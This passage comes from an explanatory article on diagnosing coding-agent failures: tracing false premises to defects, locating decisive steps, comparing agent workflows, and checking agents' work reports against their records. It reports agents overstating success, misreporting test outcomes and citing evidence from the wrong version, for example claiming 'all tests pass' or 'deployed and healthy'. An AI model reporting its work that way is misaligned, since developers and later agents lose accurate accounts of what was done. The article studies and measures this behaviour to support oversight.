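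Most false claims did no damage, and 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one. Sometimes the agent corrected itself. For example, Qwen3.8 assumed that the Qt library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but dropped this assumption when its own check failed. In other runs, the patch (the change the agent submitted) didn't depend on the false claim. This is why step 4 of the procedure matters as much as step 3.

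To find the harmful claims, two researchers divided the 188 failed runs between them. For each run, one of them wrote an edit that corrected the patch, then searched the reasoning text for false claims related to the defects. They found 182 such claims, with at least one in 127 runs (67.6%). Only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was linked to a defect. Each run had a single reader who already knew what was wrong with the patch, so the 67.6% depends heavily on individual judgement.

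In the remaining 61 runs, the researchers could not link any false claim directly to a defect. In one of them, Qwen3.6 wrote a diff by hand with the wrong line count in its header, which cut off the end of a new file and broke the build. The reasoning text contains no sign of a mistake like this, so a reader has to check the edits to catch it.

### One wrong guess, from premise to patch

In one of the failed runs, the task was to reserve certain tags, called system tags, for privileged users in NodeBB, which is forum software. At step 28, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact."

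The repository contained evidence against this guess. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case and removes surrounding spaces before storing it. The agent never checked the guess, and its patch treated the reserved tags as case-sensitive. An ordinary user could therefore enter `LOCKED`, which the patch allowed because it didn't match the reserved tag `locked`. NodeBB then stored it as `locked`, so the user could bypass the permission check.

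The benchmark's tests didn't cover this case. The run counted as a failure because of a different defect, so a reader who traced back only from the failed tests would not have reached step 28. The word "probably" was a better clue. A reader can quickly search a transcript for hedged statements about requirements and check whether any later step tested them, which can reveal defects that the tests miss.

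When Wang, Huang and colleagues corrected the claim just before the agent submitted its patch, the agent closed the loophole, and the test results stayed the same.

### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

A wrong plan doesn't usually produce an error message when the agent adopts it. The agent can read files and make edits successfully for a long time before a test shows that the plan is wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs and found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

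Wang, Xie and Huo call a step in a failed run decisive if replacing it, while leaving all earlier steps unchanged, could have made the run succeed. They define the cause of the failure as the earliest decisive step.

Taken literally, this definition would often select step 1, because a good enough first step could rescue almost any run. The annotators therefore marked a step only if the agent had settled on a wrong direction, not if it was still considering several possibilities. Two experienced annotators working independently sometimes chose different steps. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

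TrajAudit is a diagnostic program that tries to find the step where a run went wrong. A model first uses the failed test to guess which part of the run caused the failure. The program then hides any tool output that contains neither a diff nor a word such as "error" or "exception". The model can reopen hidden output if needed.

Without access to a reference solution, TrajAudit found the exact step in 52.0% of the 102 runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. It came within three steps in 65.7% of runs, and its explanation of the failure matched the annotators' in 52.9%. With a reference solution, exact matches fell slightly, to 49.0%. Wang, Xie and Huo suggest that the solution drew the model's attention to code changes and away from earlier planning mistakes.

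When TrajAudit chose the wrong step, that step was too late 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps. It tended to choose the step where the error's consequences became visible. If the real error was in the first fifth of the run, it found the exact step in only 19% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who uses such a tool should therefore start at the step it names and read backwards. Accuracy may be lower in everyday use, because none of the 102 runs had an unclear task description or failed more than one test.

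CodeTracer looks for all the steps that contributed to a failure. It arranges the run as a tree, in which steps that only gather information stay at the same level and steps that change the files or the environment start a new branch. With three different models, its F1 scores were 46% to 48%, compared with 16% to 19% when the same models read the raw log. It listed about half of the steps that annotators had marked, but 55% to 60% of the steps it listed were unmarked. These scores can't be compared with TrajAudit's because the two programs look for different things. Neither is accurate enough for reviewers to skip reading the steps it selects.

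### Rerunning from a changed step

Reading a log can suggest a cause, but testing that cause requires a rerun. The tester restores the files and the conversation to their state before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the agent continue.

In 30 randomly chosen runs, Wang, Xie and Huo tested the step that annotators had marked as where the run went wrong. The annotators replaced that step with a corrected plan or edit, without consulting the reference solution, and the agent completed the task in all 30. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't prove that each was the only cause. They also report no reruns from the same points without a correction, so some of the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A detailed correction can also do part of the agent's work.

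Wang, Huang and colleagues made their corrections later, just before the agent submitted its patch. If the agent had restarted from the false claim, it might have written a completely different patch, and they couldn't have checked whether one particular defect had disappeared. They corrected each of the 182 harmful claims separately:

| Result of correcting one claim | Reruns |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed the linked defect | 162 (89.0%) |
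| The patch passed more tests | 34 (18.7%) |
| The patch solved the whole task | 21 (11.5%) |

The revisions were small, with a median of 13 lines. Correcting all the harmful claims in a run at once solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks (11.7%). Many patches had further defects, and the tests didn't cover some of the repaired behaviour.

One of the successful corrections concerned Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The task involved iptables, the Linux firewall program, which groups its rules into built-in chains and chains that users create. The agent believed that whenever a check for a rule failed, it also had to check whether the chain existed, but only user-created chains need this second check. After receiving a message that explained the difference, the agent removed the extra check for built-in chains, and the patch passed.

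The 89.0% figure supports the conclusion that agents can usually repair a defect once someone corrects the related claim. Wang, Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that the false claims caused the defects. But a message explaining that NodeBB stores tags in lower case might lead an agent to fix the permission check even if the guess in step 28 had never influenced the code. A control group of agents asked only to review their patches again would help separate these explanations.

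Li and colleagues restarted failed runs from the beginning, with CodeTracer's diagnosis as a hint. Success rates rose for every model they tried. Restarting this way is useful for getting the task done, but it doesn't show which step caused the original failure, and part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

For the payment fix, a tester could restart the agent before round 3 and add one sentence saying that a retry may arrive while the first request is still waiting. Because a model can respond differently each time, the tester should run several attempts with the sentence and the same number without it. The tester can then run the test with two overlapping requests on each result and count how often each group charges the customer twice. If the added sentence makes a clear difference, the missing information probably mattered.

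For such a rerun, the tester needs the transcript, access to the same version of the model, and the files as they were before round 3, which a tool that saves snapshots may have kept. The rerun must use a simulated payment provider so that it doesn't charge real customers.

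## What many runs show about how agents decide

The payment agent ran one test file and then stopped. A single transcript can't show whether the model tends to do this, the harness caused it, or the agent would choose differently in another run. Finding out takes many runs, preferably ones that differ in only one respect.

### Five repair agents on 500 bugs

Ceka and colleagues mapped the decisions of five bug-repair agents. Three (AutoCodeRover, Agentless and MASAI) follow a workflow whose stages the harness largely fixes in advance. In the other two, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, the model chooses each step. All five worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which Shu and colleagues also used for TraceProbe.

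To make the logs comparable, the researchers had a model write a one-line summary of each step, which people then corrected. They merged actions with the same purpose into one node of a graph. For example, a browser search and a call to an internal search function share a node. A line connects two nodes if an agent went directly from one to the other, and its weight is the number of agents that did so. The researchers checked the result against each agent's source code and documentation.

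No line has a weight above three, so no pair of consecutive steps was common to all five agents. But the nodes with the most incoming lines belong to three activities: locating the fault, writing the patch and reproducing the bug with a test. The payment run contains the first two but lacks the third, because the agent never ran its new test against the old code.

Not every node records a decision by the model. The workflow agents wrote a reproducing test for nearly every task, most likely because their harness has a stage for it. In an Agentless log, that step shows how the developers designed the harness but little about what the model prioritized.

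Ceka and colleagues also compared the successful patches with human developers' fixes. Depending on the agent and model, 43% to 68% of the patches differed in structure from the human fix, and the share was higher for harder tasks. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the agent found the obvious solution, although a patch with a different structure can still be correct.

More worryingly, some patches pass the test that the agent wrote to reproduce the bug but fail the benchmark's tests, which this study calls overfitting. This happened in 4% to 5% of Agentless's patched tasks. For SWE-Agent, the figure was 17% to 26% in one analysis and 18% to 30% in another. The log of such a run contains a passing test for a bug that the patch may not have fixed. Both agents often wrote tests that didn't reproduce the bug; their tests triggered it in only 41% to 57% of tasks.

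The agents also differed in how often they ran a relevant existing test file. MASAI did so in 4% of cases and Agentless in 45%. AutoCodeRover did so in 100% of cases, but only because it runs all the tests by default, so the figure doesn't measure how well it chooses tests.

These rates come from 2024 models and are now out of date. The best agent solved only 19% of the tasks that take a person one to four hours. Ceka and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer agents because they attribute the differences more to the design of the harness than to the model. A later and much larger study supports this only in part.

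### Equal success, different workflows

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyses 143,209 runs by 125 agent configurations, each a combination of model, harness and settings. The models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The tasks come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent changes to public projects.

A program with fixed rules sorts every tool call into one of ten kinds, such as searching, reading, editing or testing. It uses these labels to compute six measures of how an agent works. The last column shows these measures applied to the invented payment run.

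| Measure | What it counts | Payment run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | All attempted tool calls, including failed ones | 6 |
| Exploration share | Searching and reading, as a share of executed actions | 2 of 6 |
| Code writes | Successful changes to files other than tests | 2 |
| Test runs | Calls to a test program | 2 |
| Repeated failures | Failed actions repeated immediately and unchanged | 0 |
| Unproductive tail | Actions after the last code write or passing test | 0 |

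The payment run looks efficient on every measure, but its code charges some customers twice. The measures describe how an agent works, so they can't replace checking the result.

Badertdinov and Golubev checked their program's labels by having six models label a sample of 500 actions, using a label as the reference if at least five models agreed. The program matched the reference on the kind of action for 82.4% of actions, but on whether the file was a test for only 77.0%. The measure of code writes depends on that second distinction, so it is less reliable than the count of actions. No person labelled the sample, so mistakes that the six models share would have gone unnoticed.

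The central comparison covers 60 pairs of agents. The agents in each pair used the same harness but different models, and their success rates were within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. In every pair, the two agents differed clearly on at least two of the six measures, and in 58 pairs they differed clearly on at least three.

Agents vary from run to run, so some differences between agents would appear by chance. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly split the runs of a single agent into two random halves and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.78% of the splits. Chance therefore can't explain the differences they found in the 60 pairs.

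Two agents with the same success rate can solve different tasks, which could explain some of the differences in their workflows. Three case studies avoid this problem by using tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five attempts, in the same harness. On a task from PyPSA, a library for modelling power systems, Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. In the runs shown for an astronomy library, Opus 5 ran the tests for the changed code and then the whole test suite. GPT-5.6 Sol ran a single targeted test and stopped, much like the payment agent. Recent models can therefore still stop after a narrow check, though three selected tasks don't show how often they do.

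These habits are stable enough to identify an agent. The researchers summarised each configuration in eight numbers. Four measure how much it explores, reads, writes and tests, and the others include how often it switches between kinds of action and whether it stops without a passing test. None of the numbers uses success rates, run length or tool names. They computed a profile of each configuration from half of the Python repositories, then looked for the most similar profile from the other half. This picked the right configuration from 111 candidates in 85.1% of cases.

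The agents had not all run the same tasks, so differences in tasks may have helped identify them. A second test makes it less likely that this explains the whole result. It used a separate set of 12 features and 16 configurations that had all run the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. By comparing profiles across languages, the researchers identified the right configuration in 90.3% of cases, though the rate fell to 56.3% for the least favourable split of the languages.

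In principle, a team could use such a profile to notice that a gateway had swapped the model, as happened in Hou and colleagues' test. But these profiles average many runs, and Badertdinov and Golubev didn't try to identify the model behind a single session. They also warn against using profiles to draw conclusions about an agent's reasoning, which they didn't examine.

### Failed runs and lucky successes

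*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on the Lite and Verified versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both versions, by between 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) and 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified).

Most failed runs still edited the right files. On Lite, 72.5% to 81.4% of failed patches changed every file that the reference solution changes, and on Verified 59.3% to 67.1% did. For successful patches, the share was above 90% on both. Even among successful patches, only 21.3% to 33.5% changed every function that the reference solution changes. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious if the agent never touched the expected file, but an edit to an unexpected function is not a sign of failure.

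An agent can diagnose a bug correctly and still fail to fix it. In one case, when Pylint, a program that checks Python code, searched folders recursively, it didn't skip the files the user had told it to ignore. OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus all worked out that Pylint applied the user's ignore list too late. OpenHands rewrote the method that collects the files so that it could read the user's settings, and solved the task. SWE-agent didn't make that change. Its first edit made Pylint ignore every file, and it spent the rest of the run debugging. Prometheus planned a suitable fix but kept looking up how the settings worked and hit a limit before it wrote a patch.

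An agent can also succeed through a poor process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls a success a "Lucky Pass" if the agent went through cycles of breaking and repairing code, retried failed steps blindly, skipped verification, or explored, edited and checked in a confused order. It classified 122 (10.7%) of 1,136 successful OpenHands runs, with eight models on 47 tasks, as lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

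A successful run counts as lucky if it scores below 47 out of 100. To compute the score, a program merges several other successful runs on the same task into a graph of known solutions and compares the new run with it. The formula gives up to 65 points for resembling those solutions, up to 25 for working in a sensible order, and 10 for passing the tests. An agent that solves a task in an unusual but sound way can therefore lose points, although merging several solutions reduces this problem.

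The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. In a pilot, 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs, but the pilot used a different version of the score. The 10.7% is best read as the share of successful runs that scored below a chosen threshold. The differences between models are more informative, since all eight were scored the same way.

A high process score doesn't guarantee correct code either. The payment agent searched, read, edited, tested, repaired and tested again, which is an orderly process, but its tests missed overlapping requests. If a benchmark's tests had missed them too, the run would have counted as a success with a good process.

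### How developers and agents share decisions

Most benchmarks give an agent one complete instruction and no one to talk to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how people steer agents in ordinary work. Its sessions come from public GitHub projects whose developers use Entire, the tool that saves checkpoints along with the code. The researchers search GitHub for such projects, download the transcripts, and remove personal details and credentials before publishing them.

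The collection keeps growing, so any figure from it needs a date. The April 2026 version covered 205 repositories. The September 2026 version covers 707 and has more than three times as many sessions. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. Over the same period, the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%.

The sessions come from early adopters of a new tool who were willing to publish their transcripts. They include no closed company projects, and about 16% come from Entire's own repository. The collection covers only the shared checkpoint branch, so it may miss newer projects, which by default store each checkpoint separately.

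The dataset also omits sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, because those sessions produce no commit. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results. The average session in the dataset scores 73.2 for success on their scale from 0 to 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 58.6.

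Within those limits, the data show that agents rarely ask before they decide. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response. Developers interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

The 46% is a rough figure because a small language model labelled the prompts. When the researchers checked it against 100 prompts labelled by people, it correctly identified whether the developer was objecting in 79 of them. The data on interruptions is more reliable because it comes straight from the logs.

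The logs also show when developers interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, an agent can write a plan and then make a tool call to leave planning mode. That call accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Many developers evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. This is a good moment to save a decision record, because the developer's objection often contains the reason for rejecting an option.

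In Anthropic's analysis, Claude made most of the decisions about how to do the work, but Baumann and colleagues show that developers often want a say in them. The most common type of user in their data has a stable goal and keeps correcting details of the execution. This was true even in the 41.1% of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A record that credits all such code to the agent would leave out many of the developer's decisions.

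### From a pattern to its cause

Several things usually vary at once in these studies, so it is hard to conclude from them that long runs cause failure or that a certain model tests too little.

Failed runs tend to be longer, and Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring runs and stopping them early could avoid wasted computation. But hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail, so a long run may be a sign of a hard task. In that case, a rule that stops long runs would also stop some runs that would have succeeded on hard tasks.

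A step limit can create the same pattern by itself, since an agent that hits the limit has had a long run and often has no finished patch. This probably affected the OpenHands results. The longest run in each of its four groups (successes and failures on Lite and on Verified) had between 295 and 297 steps, which looks like a cut-off. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that many of Prometheus's failures came from reaching its recursion limits.

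The study also can't show whether the harness caused the differences between the three agents. SWE-agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands on a different Sonnet configuration, and Prometheus on GPT-4o for one benchmark and Devstral Medium for the other.

Data from real projects are even harder to interpret. In SWE-chat, the share of agent-written code that ended up in a commit rose from 44.3% in the April version to 59.4% in September. Agents may have improved, but the mix of projects and agents also changed. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people. But the people, projects and tasks differed too, and one rule about the settings of GitHub's automation service produced a third of all the warnings.

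Results from different models in the same harness, and from the same model in different harnesses, are more useful. Ceka and colleagues have both kinds of results for three of their agents. The table shows the average patch size in changed lines.

| Who wrote the patch | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| SWE-Agent | 101.5 | 245.7 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 331.2 |
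| Human developers, on the same tasks | 38.7 | 38.0 |

The harness clearly affects patch length, because Agentless wrote short patches with either model. The model's effect depends on the harness. GPT-4o wrote longer patches than Claude in SWE-Agent but shorter ones in OpenHands, so testing only one of these harnesses would not show which model writes longer patches in general. A few very large patches may distort the averages, though, since OpenHands with Claude changed an average of 857 lines on easy tasks and 210 on moderate ones.

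Badertdinov and Golubev similarly compare recent models, all on the same 110 tasks. The generic harness in the table gives the model little more than a command line. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons, and the command `sed -n` prints selected lines of a file.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Actions per run | File reads through `sed -n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Generic harness, high effort | 47.2 → 42.8 | 6.9% → 58.8% |
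| Model: GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Generic harness, medium effort | 24.2 → 12.8 | 87.4% → 76.4% |
| Harness: generic to Claude Code | Opus 4.8, high effort | 33.2 → 39.8 | 61.0% → 2.8% |
| Effort: low to extra high | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 31.3 → 54.4 | 3.6% → 2.4% |

Opus 4.8 almost stopped using `sed -n` in Claude Code, which has its own tool for reading files. But use of the command changed about as much between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, when the harness stayed the same. The expectation of Ceka and colleagues falls short here because a new model can behave differently in the same harness. In these examples, the number of actions depended more on the effort setting than on the harness.

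The effort setting may also explain part of the difference in testing between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if the case studies used the same settings as the paper's main comparison. In that comparison, the Opus models ran at high effort and the GPT models at medium.

At higher effort settings, the agent mainly did more searching, reading and reviewing of its own changes, at least for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Searches and reads rose from 14.4 per run at low effort to 27.1 at extra high. The share of runs in which the agent looked over its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The number of times it ran tests went from 4.7 to 5.4 per run, a difference that could easily be chance. If the payment agent behaved the same way, a higher setting might have made it reread its diff but probably wouldn't have made it run more tests.

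Researchers need to run several models in one harness with the same settings to study the effect of the model, and one model in several harnesses to study the effect of the harness. Sahoo and colleagues made the first comparison with eight models in OpenHands, so differences between harnesses can't explain why the rate of lucky passes varied so widely.

Researchers can remove the effect of task difficulty by comparing successes and failures of the same agent on the same task. Sahoo and colleagues published an average of about five runs per model and task, which would allow this comparison. To account for the step limit, researchers can repeat the runs with a higher limit, or compare only the first 20 steps of each run, which a limit of 100 can't affect. Running every model in every harness on the same tasks, several times each, would also reveal combinations like the one in the patch-size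 table, where the effect of the model reverses.

Researchers can find out what one part of a harness does by changing only that part. Ceka and colleagues did so with Agentless running on Claude Sonnet 4. They had it write 30 reproducing tests for each of 50 bugs, then repeated this with the likely location of the fault added to the prompt. The number of tests that triggered the bug rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. Adding the location helped with 27 of the bugs but hurt with some others. For one bug in Django, a web framework, the number of tests that triggered it fell from 17 to 9.

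A team can do the same on a small scale. To learn why the payment agent ran only one test file, it could repeat the request ten times from the same commit, then ten times with another model, and ten times with an added instruction to run the whole test suite. Comparing older sessions requires no new runs, but it only works if each session's record includes the exact model, the harness version, the effort setting and the step limit.

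## Checking the agent's report against the record

The payment agent reports in its closing message that the bug is fixed, although the code still charges some customers twice. This message is a work report, the agent's account of what it did and achieved up to that point. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report often becomes the main account of the work for developers who didn't follow each step and for agents that resume the task later. A false claim can therefore lead developers to accept a faulty change and then mislead the next agent.

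### Checking one claim at a time

A report can mix accurate and inaccurate statements, so it makes sense to check each claim separately:

1. Split the report into claims. "Fixed the retry bug and ran the tests" contains two.
2. For each claim, look for evidence about the same object (such as a file, feature or server), under the same conditions (such as inputs, settings and timing) and for the same version of the code.
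3. Label the claim *supported* if the evidence covers everything the agent claimed, and *contradicted* if it shows the claim to be false. Label it *beyond the evidence* if the evidence establishes less than the agent claimed, and *undecidable* if the evidence needed is missing.

Yang and colleagues judge claims in much the same way, but use the single label "unfaithful" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that go beyond it.

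Suppose the payment agent had written a longer report with these five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A customer whose card was declined can try again | The test that failed in round 4 passes in round 6, on the final version | Supported |
| Sending the same request twice in a row causes one charge | The new test passes in round 6 | Supported |
| All tests pass | Nine tests in one file pass; no call ran any other test file | Beyond the evidence |
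| A retry never causes a second charge | In the final code, two overlapping requests both find no earlier result and both reach the provider | Contradicted |
| The fix is running on the test server | A separate program installs new versions there, and its log is unavailable | Undecidable |

The agent's claim that "all tests pass" may well be true, and anyone can check it by running the other test files. But a later run can't show what the agent knew when it wrote the report. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which audits coding agents' claims, also distinguishes between a test passing afterwards and what the agent verified during its own run. A later failure doesn't necessarily mean the report was wrong, because someone may have changed the code in the meantime.

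Khan and K S estimated that 23.4% of code-editing episodes end without a check. An agent that skips the tests and says so has still reported its work accurately, and one that doesn't mention testing has not made a false claim about it.

The "undecidable" label matters most when the log is incomplete, because a missing test run then doesn't show that the agent skipped the tests. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a model search transcripts for failures and then checked its findings in a second pass, which rejected nearly half of them. In 36% of the rejected findings, the model had claimed the agent failed to do something it may have done outside the visible log.

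Software can do part of the checking. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), mechanical checks cover whether a tool call took place, the order of events, the values in the final state, and whether a file exists and has the right type. Such checks could confirm that the payment agent ran its tests after the last edit. A person or a model must still decide whether those tests justify the claim that "a retry never causes a second charge" by comparing the claim's meaning with what the tests do.

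### A real edit and a fix that didn't work

In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and wrote: "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked at its routine again and found that it discarded all the SQL for creating the tables, because each piece began with a comment.

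A minimal, invented version of the mistake might look like this:

```python
for chunk in schema.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"):   # skip comments
        continue
    database.execute(chunk)
```

In SQL, two hyphens start a comment. If a chunk has a comment line followed by a command to create a table, this loop skips both. The skip produces no error, so the server appears to start normally until something queries a table.

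The agent made two claims. The edit supports the first, that it had added the calls. The second was that the tables would exist when the indexers needed them. For this claim, the object is the tables, the condition is a server that has just started, and the version is the code after the edit. The agent inferred the second claim from the calls it had added, so the claim went beyond that evidence. The user's restart then tested the edited code on a newly started server and contradicted the claim.

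A reviewer could have caught the problem before the restart by reading the routine, or by starting the server and listing the tables. Checking that the edit was in the diff would not have helped, because the edit was real.

### Claims that agents took back

Yang and colleagues looked for similar cases in the SWE-chat sessions from Baumann and colleagues. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept a claim about the work only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. For 56 of these, the researchers couldn't determine the relevant state of the work from the records, so they classified the other 339.

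They found eleven subtypes in four categories. A claim can belong to more than one category, so the category totals add up to more than 339.

| Category | What the agent got wrong | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235) | Completeness | 110 | Reports that all changes for a dropdown menu are in place, but other controls on the page still use text fields |
| | Behaviour under some condition | 71 | Raises a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promises complete results, but the page still asks for 100 |
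| | Partial result treated as proof | 56 | Starts a plugin with a simulated client and expects it to start normally, but it hangs in the real program |
| Misreported observations (45) | Outcome of a check | 21 | Reports "All clean" from filtered output, but a later check finds a formatting error |
| | Its own actions | 13 | Lists a chart button among seven places with a new tooltip, but added only the import there |
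| | A quantity | 11 | Reports 14 open to-do items when there are ten |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | The object | 13 | Edits a list on the settings page and reports a change to a different part of the interface |
| | The version | 12 | Reports that a fix is in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |
| | The source | 3 | Names the wrong component as the origin of some HTML |
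| Faulty explanations (42) | A cause | 25 | Blames one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| | A technical rule | 17 | Claims that a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, but the user's output contains one |

Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. In many of these cases the agent had done real work and run real checks. In one, it merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request took its code from a contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main repository instead, so the pull request hadn't changed. A reviewer who only confirmed that the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

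Evidence about the wrong version can look just as convincing. After pushing a fix, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result listed an older commit, and the new version hadn't started yet. This mismatch is easy to find if the record stores the commit with each health check, as the record for round 5 stores a file hash with each test result.

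Conditions are harder to check, because it is rarely clear from a passing test which cases it leaves out. In another case, the task required the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table already had a multi-column key, the code returned before creating the indexes. A reviewer can look for such gaps by listing the conditions in the request and finding a test for each.

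The 69.3% is based on claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted, which are unlikely to be typical. Users quickly discover that a feature doesn't work when they try it, but they may never learn that the agent gave the wrong cause for a bug. Claims that overstate success may therefore be overrepresented. Agents can also concede when the user is wrong, but Yang and colleagues compared each claim with the records, which should catch most such cases.

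The classification also involves judgement. Two researchers coded the claims independently with good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 across the eleven subtypes), but the boundaries between subtypes aren't sharp. The pull request case, for example, could count as either unfinished work or evidence attributed to the wrong place.

### How often reports contain false or unsupported claims

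Tang and colleagues provide the broadest view, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The sessions came partly from SWE-chat and partly from chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory. GPT-5.4 read each session and looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. The model had to support each finding with quotations from the conversation. A second pass removed findings that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining findings and judged 93% to be genuine.

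Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of these episodes. This is not the share of sessions or reports with a false claim, because a session can contain several episodes or none. In a typical example, a developer asked the agent to verify a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

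Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that false reports became more common, because misalignment per user turn fell over the same period. The changing mix of tools may also explain much of the increase. The share was higher for command-line agents (26.66%) than for agents built into code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common in the later months. Within each group the share still rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

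Tang and colleagues counted only errors that developers objected to, so they can't estimate how many went unnoticed. Yang and colleagues checked agents' reports directly, taking one from each session in a separate random sample from SWE-chat. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded them, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

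Yang and colleagues give no interval for the 37.24%. The usual approximation for a proportion, calculated here from their counts, is:

0.372 ± 1.96 × √(0.372 × 0.628 / 435) ≈ 0.372 ± 0.045

This gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 42%, which accounts only for chance in sampling 435 reports, not for errors of judgement or differences between these public projects and a company's own. The true share in this sample could also be higher, because the researchers counted a report as unaffected if its only doubtful claims were undecidable or missing from their list.

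The 37% includes any report with at least one unfaithful claim, even one as minor as a wrong number, so those reports weren't necessarily worthless. But more than a third is too high a rate for a team to check reports only when something looks suspicious.

### What happened after users objected

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 of the admitted cases from the report to the last activity that dealt with the problem.

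| Per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The means are well above the medians because a few cases took much longer than the rest. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool runs but not the gaps before the user's next message, so it leaves out much of the time people spent reading, thinking and testing.

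These figures also include work that would have been needed even if the agent's report had been accurate, so only part of the effort they measure was caused by the false claim. In the pull request case, the agent would have had to find the contributor's copy of the project and push the changes there even if it had reported the failed delivery straight away.

False claims can also spread. The agent that reported 14 open to-do items had also written the wrong number into a project file. It corrected the file, but the correction had to go through a pull request to reach the main branch. If nobody had objected, the next agent that read the file would have started from the wrong number.

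Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in cases of false reports, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. A model assigned the labels and the researchers reviewed them. The comparison doesn't show that false reports caused the difference, because users also get annoyed when their software doesn't work.

### Having a model check the report

Asking a model whether the agent succeeded doesn't work well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. A program had already checked the resulting state of each task, so the right answers were known. No judge scored an AUROC above 0.65 (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect) under any of the instructions tried, even with the full task specification. Confident phrases made the judges more likely to mark a task as finished,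 whether or not it was.

Simple classifiers that count words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen before. They take little enough compute to run on every session, but they only estimate whether a run failed despite reporting success, so a reviewer still has to find the false claim. The judges were older models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, checks individual claims instead. It receives the agent's report and the trajectory before that report, but not the user's later objections. It lists the checkable claims, compares each with the records and labels it faithful or unfaithful, quoting the evidence and giving a reason. The four categories of error guide its checks, which include whether the evidence belongs to the object the agent named and whether the agent completed everything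 it claimed.

As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared both methods with the researchers' labels for 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
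| Precision for unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
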